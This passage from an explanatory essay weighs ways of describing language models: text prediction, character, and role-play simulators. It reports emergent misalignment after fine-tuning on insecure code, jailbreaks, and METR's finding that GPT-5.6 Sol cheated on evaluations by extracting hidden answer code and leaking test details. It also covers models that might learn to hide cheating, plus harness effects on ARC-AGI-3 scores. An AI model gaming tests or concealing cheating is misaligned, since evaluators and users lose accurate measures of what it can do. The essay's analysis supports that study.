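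Other errors don't fit this explanation as well. Beyond its limit, 32 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. How often people write 237 can't explain an answer of 237 instead of 337. The model seems to have made a mistake in the steps of counting, keeping most of the count but losing a hundred. To predict that mistake, we would need to know more about the procedure.

### Training on insecure code

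Describing a model as a character leads to different predictions. If we heard that a programmer had been quietly putting security holes into his customers' software, we would think he was careless or malicious, and we would trust him less with other things too, such as advice about money.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a similar result for language models in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. This account follows *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper that builds on theirs. Betley's team trained well-behaved models further on examples in which an assistant writes code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful replies to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that specialises in programming.

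The matrix description allows for this, because the same matrices produce both the code and the conversation. But it gives no reason to expect the other replies to get worse rather than better or merely stranger.

In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have the effect, so further training on code is not enough to cause it. Training on insecure code framed as educational didn't have the effect either. If all that mattered was learning to produce bad code, the educational examples should have done similar harm. But they suggest a writer who is helping with a lesson, rather than one who gives flawed code to an unsuspecting customer.

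This is good evidence that a description in terms of character captures something real about these models. The evidence would be stronger if someone had used the description to predict the result, since it is easy to choose a character who fits behaviour we have already seen. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* also suggests that narrow training may instead "erode" a model's earlier safety training, so that the model loses good habits rather than acquiring a bad character. But that explanation would still have to account for why the educational examples did so much less damage.

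The character description is also compatible with the text-prediction one. Internet text has authors, and knowing what sort of person wrote the beginning of a passage helps predict the rest. A system that predicts text well will therefore probably pick up on signs of malice in a passage and continue it accordingly.

### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, combines the two descriptions. It calls the combined system of model, method for choosing tokens and user interface a *simulator*, and the characters this system can produce *simulacra*. The paper holds that it is inappropriate to say that a chatbot has beliefs or goals. A simulacrum can appear to have them to the extent that the chatbot convincingly plays a character who does.

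Users have often managed to "jailbreak" chatbots, getting them to make threats or use abusive language that their makers tried to prevent. This is puzzling if we think of the chatbot as an assistant with fixed aims. Describing it as continuing the part that the conversation has set up explains why jailbreaks work, because a user who writes a different opening may get a different character. The description is also a reason not to read much into a threat, since the chatbot is only producing what a threatening character would say.

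That last piece of advice is less reassuring than it sounds. When an actor playing a murderer waves a knife, the audience stays seated because it knows the actor has his own aims, such as staying out of prison. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", so there may be nobody behind the role to stop the performance. They concede that if a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

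List's requirement that a goal make a difference to what a system does supports the same conclusion. If a chatbot playing a blackmailer sends a real blackmail letter, but would have sent a polite one if it had been playing a clerk, the part it was playing made the difference. Anyone trying to predict the next letter would need to know which part the chatbot was playing, even if they refused to call this a goal.

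The character needn't be very rational. An ideally rational agent who gives a 70% chance of rain would give a 30% chance of no rain. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4's estimates broke rules like this one in systematic ways. This is a reason not to treat GPT-4 as an ideal reasoner. But people's estimates go wrong in a similar way, so the result doesn't count against treating GPT-4 as a human-like character.

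### Consistent errors and scattered errors

If a model has a fixed wrong goal, its errors should all tend in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses a standard formula from statistics to measure how far they do:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and we ask three models the same question many times.

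| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 104 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 96 half the time, 104 half the time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| 100 half the time, 104 half the time | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first appears to be aiming at something other than the right answer. The paper compares failures like the first model's to the pursuit of a wrong objective, and failures like the second's to industrial accidents.

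*The Hot Mess of AI* claims that when AI systems act undesirably, they often aren't behaving consistently with any goal. The title comes from Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are harder to describe by a single goal. In an artificial test environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models got larger. If the same were true of models in use, people who want to predict harm would have less reason to look for a hidden aim and more reason to plan for accidents.

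The measure is useful, but neither result settles whether a system has a goal. When GPT-4 repeatedly answers 30 for lists of 29 letters, the error is consistent, yet nobody thinks it is trying to promote the number 30. A system may also pursue a goal in inconsistent ways. The dot that had to get round a wall could go north or south, so an observer who recorded only its first move would see a lot of variance, while one who recorded where it ended up would see none. Errors caused by a wrong goal might therefore look inconsistent if researchers score the individual steps, but consistent if they score the outcomes.

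The amount of variance also depends on how the computer chooses tokens. "Embers" used a setting that always picks the most probable token. Asking the same question repeatedly at this setting should produce almost no variance, so nearly all of the error on that question would count as bias. The same matrices could score much higher for incoherence with a more random setting.

### Whether cheating counts as success

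METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited bugs in the test environment, or used methods that the task didn't allow, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark the final submission.

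| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule for counting cheating can change the measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task ten times, solves it properly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure (METR's usual rule), 57% if those attempts are excluded (four out of seven), and 70% if cheating counts as success. So the horizon is less than eight hours under METR's usual rule and more than eight hours under the other two.

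The three rules correspond to different tasks. An employer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes the tests by looking up the answers may do nothing else. Someone who wants to know whether the model can get around restrictions might count many of the same attempts as successes. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so that rule isn't neutral. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond its rivals partly on other test results and the long-term trend.

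We have reason to expect the model to cheat by extracting the hidden code if we describe it as trying to get a high score, but not if we describe it as trying to do the task. But METR thinks the amount of cheating can also depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so a simple desire for high scores can't fully explain the cheating.

METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If future models show much less of it, METR says it could become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. An honest model and one that conceals its cheating perfectly would produce the same test results. Investigators would need other information to tell them apart, and METR says getting it requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

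### Where the system ends

To play a game, a language model needs other software, called a *harness*, to send it the state of the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, ran Astra with two harnesses, using several levels of reasoning effort with each. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

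| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the amount of reasoning makes a big difference to how well Astra plays, though oddly it did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning makes hardly any difference. So whether Astra needs to reason carefully to solve these games depends on the software it is combined with.

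OpenAI had reported a similar difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with a harness that kept the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations.

Both scores depend on help from outside the matrices, although the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, gives less of it. The notes in the Standard harness are outside the matrices, and a model without any memory of its previous moves would presumably do much worse. The Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions for human players in one respect, since people don't have to forget their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it allows a fair comparison between models from different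 companies. Similarly, we can count a chess program's endgame table as part of the program or as a reference book, but to compare two programs we have to make the same choice for both.

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison gave Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

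ARC Prize also tried Astra with a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize says these results should be read as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A company that connects Astra to its own files and software will have another system, and neither 62.7% nor 99.9% measures how reliable that system will be.
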